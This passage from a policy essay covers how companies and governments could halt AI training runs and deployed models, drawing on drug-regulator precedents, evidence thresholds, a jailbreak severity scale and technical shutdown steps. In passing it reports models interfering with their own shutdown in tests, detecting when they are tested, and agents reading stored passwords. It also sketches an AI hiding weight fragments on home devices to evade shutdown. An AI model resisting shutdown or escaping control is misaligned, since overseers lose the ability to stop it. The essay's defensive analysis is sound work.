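The simplest way to make the power to halt a model independent of the boardroom is to give it to someone outside it. A company could keep a rota of senior engineers so that one is always on duty and can pause any training run, test or internal agent without asking anyone. The board would grant this power in writing beforehand, and nobody could remove an engineer during a shift without the safety committee's consent. Had OpenAI had such a rota in 2023, an engineer on duty would have held the power on all five days of the dispute, whoever was chief executive. Staff would also have been more likely to trust a colleague working from an agreed list of alarms than an order from one side.

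OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts comes close to covering a leadership dispute, but the company hasn't said publicly what happens if an executive tells the on-call staff to leave the activity running.

Many oil rigs and building sites let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe. For a large training run, it would be better to let any employee stop her own work and demand an answer from the duty officer within the hour, but let only the duty officer stop the whole run. If every employee could stop it, there would be too many mistaken stops. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly stopping the run in a given year, the company would face four or five mistaken stops a year.

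Duty officers may also be too reluctant to pause a model. Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. An officer who has to justify every pause to annoyed colleagues will probably make the same mistake, so the company should ask for a written reason whether she acts on a serious alert or lets it pass.

### The dismissals of October 2026

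A power to stop work is of little use if people expect to lose their jobs for using it. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October, and gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of why.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

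Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

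Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. None of the three is known to have stopped any work. Still, an engineer deciding at 3 a.m. whether to call an evaluator will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over sharing information, whatever the real reason.

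Existing whistleblower protections only partly cover this situation. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its safety policy, and it sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but a private evaluator such as METR may not count as either.

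A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, since details of its security could help somebody steal the weights. To protect those secrets while still letting employees speak to evaluators, it could agree in advance with each evaluator which employees may talk to the evaluator, through which channel and about what. The company would not punish employees for anything they said within those limits. If it thought an employee had gone outside them, it could cut off her access to sensitive systems at once, but would keep paying her until someone outside management had reviewed the case. The same review should cover anyone dismissed within, say, a year of ordering a pause.

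### Keeping a halt in force during the dispute

Suppose a duty officer at OpenAI had paused a training run on the Sunday afternoon, while Murati was in charge, before Shear took over that evening. A pause like this should continue until someone with undisputed authority lifts it. Otherwise each new chief executive, or each person claiming to be one, could restart the run before hearing why it was stopped.

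Lifting the pause could require both the chief executive and the chair of the safety committee. If two people claim to be chief executive, the chair could decide alone. If the committee is also in dispute, as OpenAI's whole board was in 2023, the decision should pass to an outsider the company named in advance, such as a retired judge advised by an evaluator. A Delaware court can rule on who lawfully runs a company registered there, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, but even a fast case would probably take weeks.

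Pausing a 90-day training run for the five days of OpenAI's crisis would have delayed it by less than 6%, which the company could have absorbed. Cutting off customers for five days because of a dispute among directors would have been far worse. A duty officer's pause on training and internal work can therefore have no time limit, but an order to withdraw a model from customers should need a second signature and lapse after 48 hours unless the safety committee or a government confirms it.

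## How much evidence to require, with lessons from emergency drug withdrawals

Anyone with the power to halt a model, whether a minister or an engineer on night duty, needs to know how much evidence justifies doing so. If they must wait for proof, the order will usually come too late, but companies and courts will soon stop taking the power seriously if a rumour is enough. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. They often have to judge whether a few deaths among a great many patients are a coincidence, and patients can die if regulators wrongly withdraw a drug or wrongly leave it on the market.

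### The powers a drug regulator can choose from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts have several ways to stop a medicine, with different standards of evidence.

| Power | Who can use it | What they must find | The company's chance to object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Imminent hazard" suspension of an approved drug (US) | The health secretary only | An imminent hazard to public health | An expedited hearing afterwards |
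| Licence suspension for a vaccine or other biologic (US) | The FDA commissioner, or a centre director by delegation | Reasonable grounds to believe the product is unsafe, or breaks another licence condition, and so endangers health | The rule doesn't directly provide for a hearing |
| Clinical hold on a trial (US) | An FDA division director | An unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to judge the risk | A discussion first, unless the danger is immediate |
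| Urgent procedure (EU) | A member state or the European Commission | A safety concern serious enough to consider suspension | A review by an expert committee |
| Request to withdraw voluntarily (US) | The FDA | Nothing in law | The company can refuse |

Congress created the imminent-hazard power in 1962 and forbade the health secretary to delegate it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health*, officials can declare a hazard at any point in a chain of events that may end in harm, even if nobody has been injured. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would make officials wait for a listed incident.

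The government told a court in March 2026 that the FDA has no other "interim orders" for an approved drug. According to the FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), the agency often relies on public warnings and informal requests instead. In April 2020, for example, it asked every maker of the heartburn drug ranitidine to withdraw it. If a company resists a new safety warning on its label, the formal steps set out in the brief can take about 90 days, and longer if the company appeals.

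In the EU, a national government can immediately suspend a medicine on its own territory if public health urgently requires it. It must give its reasons to the other member states, the Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) by the next working day. Under the urgent procedure, an expert committee then has 60 days to recommend what the whole EU should do.

### Phenformin, 1977

Phenformin was a pill for adult diabetics that could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking it off the market. On 22 April 1977 a consumer organisation petitioned the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend it, according to the judge's account of the case (Corcoran, *Memorandum and Order*). Califano did so on 25 July, 94 days after the petition.

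The evidence was good enough to act on, even though the FDA's estimate of deaths from phenformin ranged from four to 60 a month. Califano let general sales continue for up to 90 days so that patients could switch treatments safely, and he arranged a limited supply for the few who still needed the drug. At the FDA's estimated rates, 12 to 180 people could have died in that time if doctors had kept prescribing it as before.

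Seven doctors and six patients sued on 29 August, arguing that data available for so long couldn't show an emergency. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), decided on 25 October, the judge refused to block the suspension. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely during the months that ordinary withdrawal proceedings would take, even if there was no crisis. He also held that the decision wasn't arbitrary just because respectable scientists disagreed about it.

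No secretary had used the power before, and none seems to have used it since. A power that only a cabinet member can use, and cannot delegate, may well stay unused until the case for it has been strong for months.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

On 11 March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. Norway and Iceland followed the same day, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Germany's vaccine institute had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among about 1.6 million people vaccinated. Italy had much less evidence, and the head of its medicines agency, Nicola Magrini, called the suspension a political choice, made because Germany, France and other countries had stopped.

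On 18 March the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. It had reviewed 25 cases of the rarest clots among about 20 million people vaccinated in Europe. France, Germany and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day, but YouGov polls that month found that more than half of people in Germany, France and Spain considered it unsafe. In April the EMA found that the vaccine probably caused the clots, very rarely. The governments that stopped using it were right to suspect a link, but that doesn't mean stopping was worth it during a deadly wave of infections.

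A minister who sees ten neighbouring countries stop using a drug may think there are ten pieces of evidence when there is only one. The same could easily happen with AI if one government halts a model and its allies feel they have to follow. The EU's next-working-day rule is a good remedy. A government that halts a model should send its evidence to other governments within a day and say which parts it gathered itself.

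A month later, the same kind of clot appeared in people in the United States who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Marks and Schuchat, 2021) recommended a pause on 13 April, after six cases among more than 6.8 million doses. That is fewer than one case per million doses, but all six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and the combination of clots with low blood platelets was so unusual that chance was an unlikely explanation. Officials wanted time to warn the public and to let doctors learn about the condition, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors needed to know about it because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

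The pause ended after ten days, on 23 April, with a new warning on the vaccine. By then officials had confirmed 15 cases, including three deaths, among about eight million doses, and had found out who was most at risk.

The health research organisation KFF polled Americans in the second half of April and found that fewer than half were confident in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, compared with about seven in ten for Pfizer's and Moderna's. So the pause probably damaged confidence in that vaccine but not in its competitors. It is harder to say whether the pause reduced vaccination overall. Daily vaccinations began to fall at about the same time, but many of the keenest people had already had a dose.

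The pause also caused little disruption in the United States, where fewer than one dose in 20 had come from Johnson & Johnson and the other two vaccines were plentiful. Many European countries lacked plentiful alternatives when they stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine. Evidence that justifies a halt where people have a good substitute may not justify one where they don't. For an AI model, the substitute is often an earlier version, so a halt is much easier to justify if the developer keeps one ready.

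### Elevidys and Ixchiq, 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In June 2025, after two teenage boys died following treatment, its maker, Sarepta, stopped supplying it to patients who could no longer walk. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy. On Friday 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and Sarepta refused.

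Sarepta said it had found "no new or changed safety signals" in younger patients at an earlier stage of the disease, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025). Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) added that the third death involved a different therapy, given at a different dose and made by a different process. These were reasonable points, but the FDA suspected the modified virus that both therapies use to carry genes into the body.

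The company gave in on Monday evening, partly to protect its relationship with the regulator, and stopped shipping at the close of business on Tuesday (BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*). Companies almost always comply with such requests, and four days is quick for the drug industry. In the 72-hour example, the model would have finished copying out its own weights a day before shipments stopped.

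Shipments for patients who could walk resumed within about a week, after investigators concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). But three other deaths had prompted the FDA's request, and the agency's announcement addressed none of them, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys*. This kind of mismatch is easier to spot when a regulator writes down its reasons at the start.

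The FDA was much faster with Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. On 6 August 2025 it approved stronger warnings on the label. On 15 August staff found reports of four more serious cases, bringing the total to 32 worldwide, three of them fatal. On 21 August they asked the maker, Valneva, whether it would stop distribution, and it didn't agree. The FDA suspended the licence by telephone the next day, effective 1:35 p.m. (FDA, 2025). *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, remarks on the speed. Elevidys is also a biologic, so the FDA could apparently have used the same power against Sarepta in July.

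Vinay Prasad, the official who suspended Ixchiq, set out the evidence in a memorandum (Prasad, in *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*). Five patients, one of whom died, had tested positive for the vaccine strain of the virus, so the vaccine almost certainly caused their illness. The comparison of benefits and risks for travellers to an outbreak is less secure than this evidence. The first two columns of figures below come from the FDA's analysis, and the last divides the serious reports by the doses given.

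| Travellers, per 100,000 doses | Hospital stays prevented | Serious reactions assumed | Serious reactions reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65, up to four weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Under 65, six months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over, up to four weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 65 and over, six months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

For short trips, the vaccine does more harm than good at both the assumed and the reported rates. For a six-month stay, the benefit outweighs the harm at the reported rates but not at the assumed ones. Prasad notes that such reports usually undercount reactions and that the analysis assumed the vaccine was 97% effective, which nobody had shown. The more pessimistic assumed rates may therefore be right, but the conclusion for long stays depends on them. The memorandum also overstates the total number of doses by 2,000. That error doesn't affect the rates, but a second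 reader might have caught it.

Valneva contested the suspension and had not heard back when it gave up its US application in January 2026, according to Valneva (2026). The FDA then revoked the licence at the company's request (FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026)), making permanent a suspension that had taken one day to impose and had lasted five months.

### Weighing the expected harm against the cost of a halt

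In each of these cases, officials had to compare the harm a halt might prevent with the harm it would cause. The simplest rule is to halt when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm the halt would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of halting. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the minimum probability needed, *C* ÷ *H*.

In a hypothetical case, a public model could help attackers shut down a power grid, according to one test. If the test is right, leaving the model in use would cause $10 billion of harm on average, including $1 billion in the next three days. Investigators need those three days to check the test. Withdrawing the model would cost its users and developer $10 million a day, and banning it permanently would cost $5 billion.

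| Measure | Harm prevented if the test is right | Cost | Probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-day pause | $1 billion | $30 million | 3% |
| Permanent ban | $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% |

If officials put the chance that the test is right at 5%, the pause prevents $50 million of harm on average and costs $30 million, so they should order it. A ban would prevent $500 million of harm on average but cost $5 billion, so they should not order one yet. Three days later they will know more, and if the probability has risen to 60%, the ban is worth its cost. If it has fallen to 1%, they should put the model back in service.

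A short pause needs less evidence mainly because it causes much smaller losses. It also prevents less harm, since it covers only three days, and the calculation has to allow for that. Judge Corcoran similarly considered the harm phenformin was likely to do during the proceedings, rather than over its whole time on the market.

The rule also implies that most justified pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. If officials order 20 pauses, each with a 5% chance of preventing harm, about 19 will be false alarms. Together the pauses cost $600 million and prevent $1 billion of harm on average, so the policy is worthwhile. Officials should explain this before the first pause, because the same explanation will sound like an excuse afterwards.

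The probability needed to justify a halt falls sharply near a point of no return. If a thief is about to finish copying the model's weights and a three-day halt would stop the theft, the halt might prevent the whole $10 billion of harm, so a probability of 0.3% would be enough.

Someone can use the formula to justify almost anything by imagining a large enough harm. If an official claims that $10 trillion is at stake, the formula justifies a three-day pause when the probability of harm is only 0.0003%, which nobody can tell from zero. Costs are also easy to underestimate. They should include lost confidence that outlasts the halt, as with AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the chance that staff will take the next warning less seriously. The formula is useful for comparing measures and exposing assumptions, but a halt authority also needs a minimum standard of evidence.

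### Acting first and holding the hearing afterwards

The US Constitution normally requires the government to hear a company's side before taking away something valuable, such as a licence, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for emergencies. In 1908 it let Chicago seize and destroy food that inspectors thought was rotten, and in 1981 it upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a surface mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public.

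In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) the Court said such cases had three things in common: the action served an important public interest, there was a special need for very prompt action, and a government official had decided it was necessary under a narrowly drawn law. A halt during a real AI emergency should easily meet the first two conditions. The third is a good reason to pass a law specifically for halts, since the government would struggle to show that export rules were narrowly drawn for this purpose.

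The hearing also has to follow quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) the Court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer without a prior hearing, but had to offer him a prompt one afterwards. How soon the hearing must come depends on the circumstances. In 1988 the Court accepted a system under which a suspended bank president could wait 90 days for a decision, but he was already under criminal indictment, which made a baseless suspension less likely.

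A company whose main product is off the market can't wait 90 days. The AI Kill Switch Act would treat the Secretary's silence as a refusal to reconsider, so the company could have to go to court before anyone answered its arguments. It would be fairer if someone who took no part in the order heard the company within three days and answered in writing within seven. The halt could stay in force in the meantime.

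In the phenformin case, the court asked whether Califano had drawn a rational connection between the facts and his decision. A judge reviewing the halt would probably apply the same test rather than ask whether the halt was correct. The government can meet that test with uncertain evidence, but it needs to have recorded that evidence.

### A clinical hold for training runs

The clinical hold is the best model for pausing a training run. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), an FDA official can order a hold by telephone with a brief explanation and has up to 30 days to send full written reasons. A hold can stop some trials of a drug and leave others running. Patients already in a halted trial normally stop taking the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

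Under FDA's *MAPP 6030.1* (2018), division directors and acting division directors can put a drug trial on hold, so the official doesn't have to be senior and a vacancy need not disable the power. The threshold is low because the drug is still experimental and the public doesn't yet depend on it. On the day Sarepta refused to stop selling Elevidys, the FDA put the company's trials for another muscle disease on hold without needing Sarepta's agreement. A model in training is in a similar position, since pausing it cuts off no customers.

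The FDA can also impose a hold because it lacks enough information to assess the risk. This is probably the most valuable feature to copy. An official overseeing AI who had this power wouldn't have to prove that a training run was dangerous. If an alarm had gone off and the developer couldn't produce its monitoring logs or recent test results, the official could pause the run until the developer provided them. The law should list the required information beforehand, so that an official couldn't keep a run paused by making up new requests.

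Thirty days is too long to wait for reasons in an AI crisis, and 24 hours seems achievable if the first version can be a single page. The FDA promises to try to resolve a problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. When it proposed this rule, one objector complained that such an attempt could be anything from a casual phone call to something much more formal, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. A rule for AI should be more specific, and one call to the developer's duty officer, with an hour to reply, would be enough.

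### A written minimum of evidence

A halt authority should set its minimum standards before a crisis, when nobody knows which company or official they will help. A reasonable set might look like this:

| Measure | Minimum evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Pause a training run or internal test for up to three days | One specific observation that an analyst has examined, or required information that the developer can't produce |
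| Withdraw a model from customers for up to 48 hours | A test result that a second team has repeated, or two records from independent systems |
| Keep it withdrawn for longer | Reasonable grounds to believe it is dangerous, in writing, after the developer has replied |
| Ban it permanently | The danger is more likely real than not, after a full hearing |

The first row excludes rumours and purely theoretical fears, but a single log entry could satisfy it. The second row needs an exception for cases where waiting for a second team would take officials past the point of no return. In those cases, officials should be able to act on one result, with a halt of 24 hours instead of 48.

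The official should also answer a few fixed questions in writing. Califano's criteria for phenformin adapt well:

- How bad could the harm be in the time it takes to investigate properly?
- How likely is it to happen in that time?
- What would happen to people who rely on the model, and what could they use instead?
- Is a full investigation likely to end in a permanent restriction anyway?
- Would a narrower measure protect the public just as well?

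AI cases require a sixth question, whether other public models can do the same thing. Anthropic and the government disagreed on this question in June 2026.

The developer should see the evidence as well, because it knows the model best and may be able to explain an odd result in minutes. If the evidence is secret, the government can show it to a few of the developer's staff who already hold security clearances.

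### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Officials and developers also need a common way to describe how serious a finding is. Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for years. After the June suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. It scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
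| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

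The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. Amazon's finding in June would probably also have scored zero, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Officials might have disputed that score, but the two sides would at least have been arguing about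 the same question.

Because the scale measures capability gain against other available models, two companies that release equally dangerous models can each point to the other's and score their own jailbreaks at zero. A government should therefore also consider how much harm the capability could do, regardless of who else offers it. The scale also covers only hacking, so it would not help with a model that copies its own weights or resists a shutdown.

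The draft also doesn't say when a government should halt a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. In a crisis, confirming the severity may take the most time. A halt authority could instead use provisional scores and be required to decide within an hour on a suspected CJS-4 and within a day on a suspected CJS-3. Since first scores will often be wrong, a second team should be able to raise or lower them.

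### What drug regulators know that AI officials don't

The comparison with medicine is weakest on data. The FDA knew that six people had developed a rare clot out of about 6.8 million doses given, and it had a rough idea of how many cases to expect by chance. AI officials seldom have any of these numbers. Developers don't agree on what counts as a case, and few people outside a company know how many tasks its agents have performed.

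Drug regulators also start with clinical trials, in which some patients receive the drug and others don't. Tests of AI models are less informative about rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that performs a million similar tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold because some models can detect when they are being tested.

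Harm from a medicine usually builds up patient by patient, so the first few cases can serve as a warning, but the first serious AI case might be a catastrophe. A model's weights can also spread during the investigation, while a suspended vaccine stays in storage. Both differences are reasons to act earlier and on weaker evidence than a drug regulator would, as long as the halt is short.

Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Developers could report each month how many hours their agents ran, how many serious alerts they raised and how many of those proved real. After a year, an official who received a warning at night could at least look up how often similar warnings had been correct.

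## Carrying out the order and keeping essential services running

An official with enough evidence to order a halt still needs engineers to carry it out on particular machines, and they may not have the technical means. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening. Where somebody could have, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly technical ability in cases involving agents and physical machines. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a new law won't stop an agent unless somebody has also built a way to stop it.

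| Target | Steps, in order | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Save a checkpoint, stop the jobs, lock every stored copy | Probably minutes to stop, but days to find every copy |
| Released model | Refuse new requests at the developer and each cloud host, end running tasks, unload the model | Under five hours for Fable 5 |
| Internal deployment | Withdraw credentials, block outgoing traffic, record the agents' state, stop them | Probably minutes for one known agent; ten days for OpenAI's research model and its relatives |

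### Stopping a training run

Saving a checkpoint is quick. For a model with a trillion weights, the checkpoint must hold both the weights and the running averages that guide training, roughly 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes in total. Storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second can save that in 140 seconds.

Stopping training jobs is routine. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If the model might do harm while a checkpoint is saving, engineers should skip the save and accept losing the work done since the last one. A developer that saves every hour would lose half an hour of work on average.

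Reinforcement learning needs more care because the model acts in test environments while it learns. Engineers should disconnect those environments from the network before saving anything.

Finding all the copies of the model's weights takes longest. In July, OpenAI found another checkpoint after it thought it had finished. A developer can prepare by encrypting every copy and keeping the keys in one place. Withdrawing access to the keys locks all the stored copies at once, including any that staff have forgotten. This doesn't affect copies already loaded into a chip's memory, so staff also have to stop the jobs using them. Locking is better than deleting, because investigators may need the weights and nobody can undo a mistaken deletion.

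### Withdrawing a released model

A developer can refuse new requests on its own service within minutes, but customers may also reach the model through cloud companies. An order should therefore go to the developer and every cloud company hosting the model at the same time. If it goes only to the developer, the model stays available through each cloud company until the developer contacts that company, and a developer in the middle of a leadership dispute may not do so.

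Perez would require a working means of stopping an agentic system at every site where somebody could halt it, and would give authorities emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. That power would help if a developer refused to act or couldn't, but it is less precise than having the developer stop the system. A cloud company knows which models it offers under its own name but can't easily tell what a customer is running on rented machines, and switching off a whole cluster could take down unrelated services.

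O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, recommend that developers state in customer contracts that they may restrict or withdraw a model. They also warn developers to be careful about partners who hold the model's weights. It is too late to start negotiating these terms with a distributor once a crisis has begun.

### Stopping agents in the middle of a task

An agent can hold passwords, run programs on several machines and hand work to other agents, so stopping one process may leave the rest of the task running. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends isolating a suspect agent by withdrawing its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its task queue and saving a snapshot of its environment.

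Withdrawing credentials is not enough without the network block, because many systems issue temporary passes that stay valid for an hour or so after somebody cancels the account behind them. An agent could keep using such a pass until it expired.

Perez compares some shutdowns to those in a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak that operators are trying to prevent. Abruptly stopping an agent that is moving money or patient records poses a similar problem. The best protection is in the surrounding software. For example, a well-designed database automatically reverses an unfinished change when the connection drops. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so these controls must work without the model's cooperation.

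### Choosing the mildest step that works

Many incidents don't need a full halt. O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment corrections" for measures that a developer can combine, from blocking a single user to destroying the model. The table lists the main ones in rough order of severity, with suggestions for when each is enough.

| Step | Enough when | Not enough when |
| --- | --- | --- |
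| Limit users | Investigators know which accounts are responsible, or can vet a short list of safe ones | Attackers can open new accounts or steal approved ones |
| Remove a capability | The danger lies in one skill or tool, such as web browsing | People keep finding ways around the filter |
| Slow the model | Harm grows with volume, as in mass phishing | A single answer can do the damage |
| Return to an earlier model | The danger is new in the latest version | The earlier version has it too |
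| Suspend the model | Nobody knows the cause yet, or milder steps have failed | The model is also running inside the company |
| Shut it down and lock the weights | The model is acting against its operators, or thieves are after the file | Copies exist elsewhere |

Slowing a model by capping each account's use works only if the developer checks who opens accounts. If each account is capped at 1,000 answers an hour, an attacker who needs a million answers must wait 100 hours with ten accounts, but only one hour with 1,000 accounts.

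O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with two invented cases. In one, journalists discover that political operatives are using a company's agents to destabilise a small country. The company brings back an hourly limit on prompts for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. The limit stays in place for several months while the company identifies the people responsible.

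In the other case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters faster than it can repair them, and that company's model starts giving out instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The company considers exempting approved customers, but attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone. This case is a strong argument against promising any customer a permanent exemption, however important its work.

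The milder steps also matter because full withdrawal becomes harder as more people rely on a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. Fable 5, by contrast, was available to hundreds of millions of people within three days, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

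### Proving that an order is real when networks are down

Engineers ordered to switch off a company's main product will reasonably want to know that the order is genuine. A familiar voice on the phone is no longer strong evidence. In a case that became public in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals who had used AI to imitate colleagues on a video call.

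The usual ways of checking a halt order may also fail at the same time. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency all had technical failures within about a week. Microsoft's outage on 11 November hit Outlook email and Teams, and the company partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had started to install in the summer (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press, 2026). An agency that planned to email a halt order through Outlook and confirm it on Teams would have lost both channels in that outage.

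Two days later, the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. An update had crashed the network that links air traffic control, according to sources cited in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). That network carries both voice and flight data, according to Airways' *Explained*, so voice was not an independent backup for data. The Trump administration found no sign that the November failures were connected or that criminals had caused them. This is more worrying for a halt authority than an attack would be, because ordinary maintenance could cut its communications on any day.

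A digital signature lets a developer check that an order is genuine, even when networks are down. The government keeps a secret key and gives each developer the matching public key in advance. An official signs the order with the secret key, and the developer checks the signature with the public key on a computer that needs no network connection. Changing even one letter of the order makes the check fail. The order and its signature are short enough to send by satellite link or by courier on a memory stick. Each order should carry a number, a time and an exact technical identifier for the model, so that nobody can reuse an old order or apply it to a different model.

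For telephone calls, the two sides can keep matching sealed cards of one-time codes. The official reads out one code and the duty officer answers with the code paired with it, which proves to each that the other is genuine. A caller guessing an eight-digit code has a one in 100 million chance of getting it right. The cards should be on paper, because a model under suspicion might be able to read anything on its developer's network. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys.

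A valid code or signature shows that the sender has the cards or the key, but that person may have since left office. The government should therefore replace the cards and the key whenever the list of authorised officials changes.

Some genuine orders will still arrive without proof. A sensible rule is to act at once on measures that would do little harm if the order were false, and to verify the order before taking the rest. If a plausible caller can't supply a code, the duty officer could pause training and internal agents for an hour while she calls back on a number she already holds, and leave customers connected until she has confirmation. To keep hoaxers from exploiting this rule, the company could allow only one unverified pause a day.

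### Confirming the stop and keeping the evidence

Officials need their own way to check that a model has stopped. They can test a public model by sending it requests from several countries and through each cloud host. These tests don't show whether the model is still running internally. To check that, officials need the developer's list of copies and the cloud company's records of which machines are busy.

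Electricity use is a useful cross-check on whether a cluster has stopped. 10,000 chips drawing 700 watts each at full load use 7 megawatts, and that figure drops sharply when they stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates inspection and continuous monitoring of data centres as ready to use, with no technical obstacle. But power readings can only confirm that a whole cluster is idle. If the developer switches the same chips to another model, as it is entitled to do, an inspector has to look at the software.

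Engineers can easily destroy evidence while carrying out an order. Cutting the power erases a machine's working memory, which may contain the agent's plans and the passwords it had collected. Blocking the network first gives engineers time to record the memory before they stop the machine. *SoK* also recommends keeping the agent's conversation history, the documents it retrieved and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

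Automatic deletion can also destroy evidence, though more slowly. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The June suspension ended within 30 days, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the Medicare breach. A halt order should therefore suspend routine deletion as soon as it arrives. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve records, but such detail is unusual. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, found binding stop requirements in only seven, and found none that fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

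### Copies and rivals that an order can't reach

O'Brien and colleagues say that their measures are "largely unenforceable" against models whose weights are public. For such models, a government can do little more than slow new downloads and warn likely victims.

A stolen copy of a frontier model is somewhat easier to pursue, because the thief needs a lot of expensive hardware to run it at scale. Cloud companies could search their own machines for it. A foreign company that already holds a copy is harder to deal with, because an American order normally applies to data centres abroad only if an American firm controls them.

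An AI system might also hide copies of itself. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights across many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program to reassemble them when the news suggests that the shutdown is ending. Nobody has reported this happening, and the system would first need access to many devices, but the possibility is still a reason to search for copies before declaring the shutdown successful.

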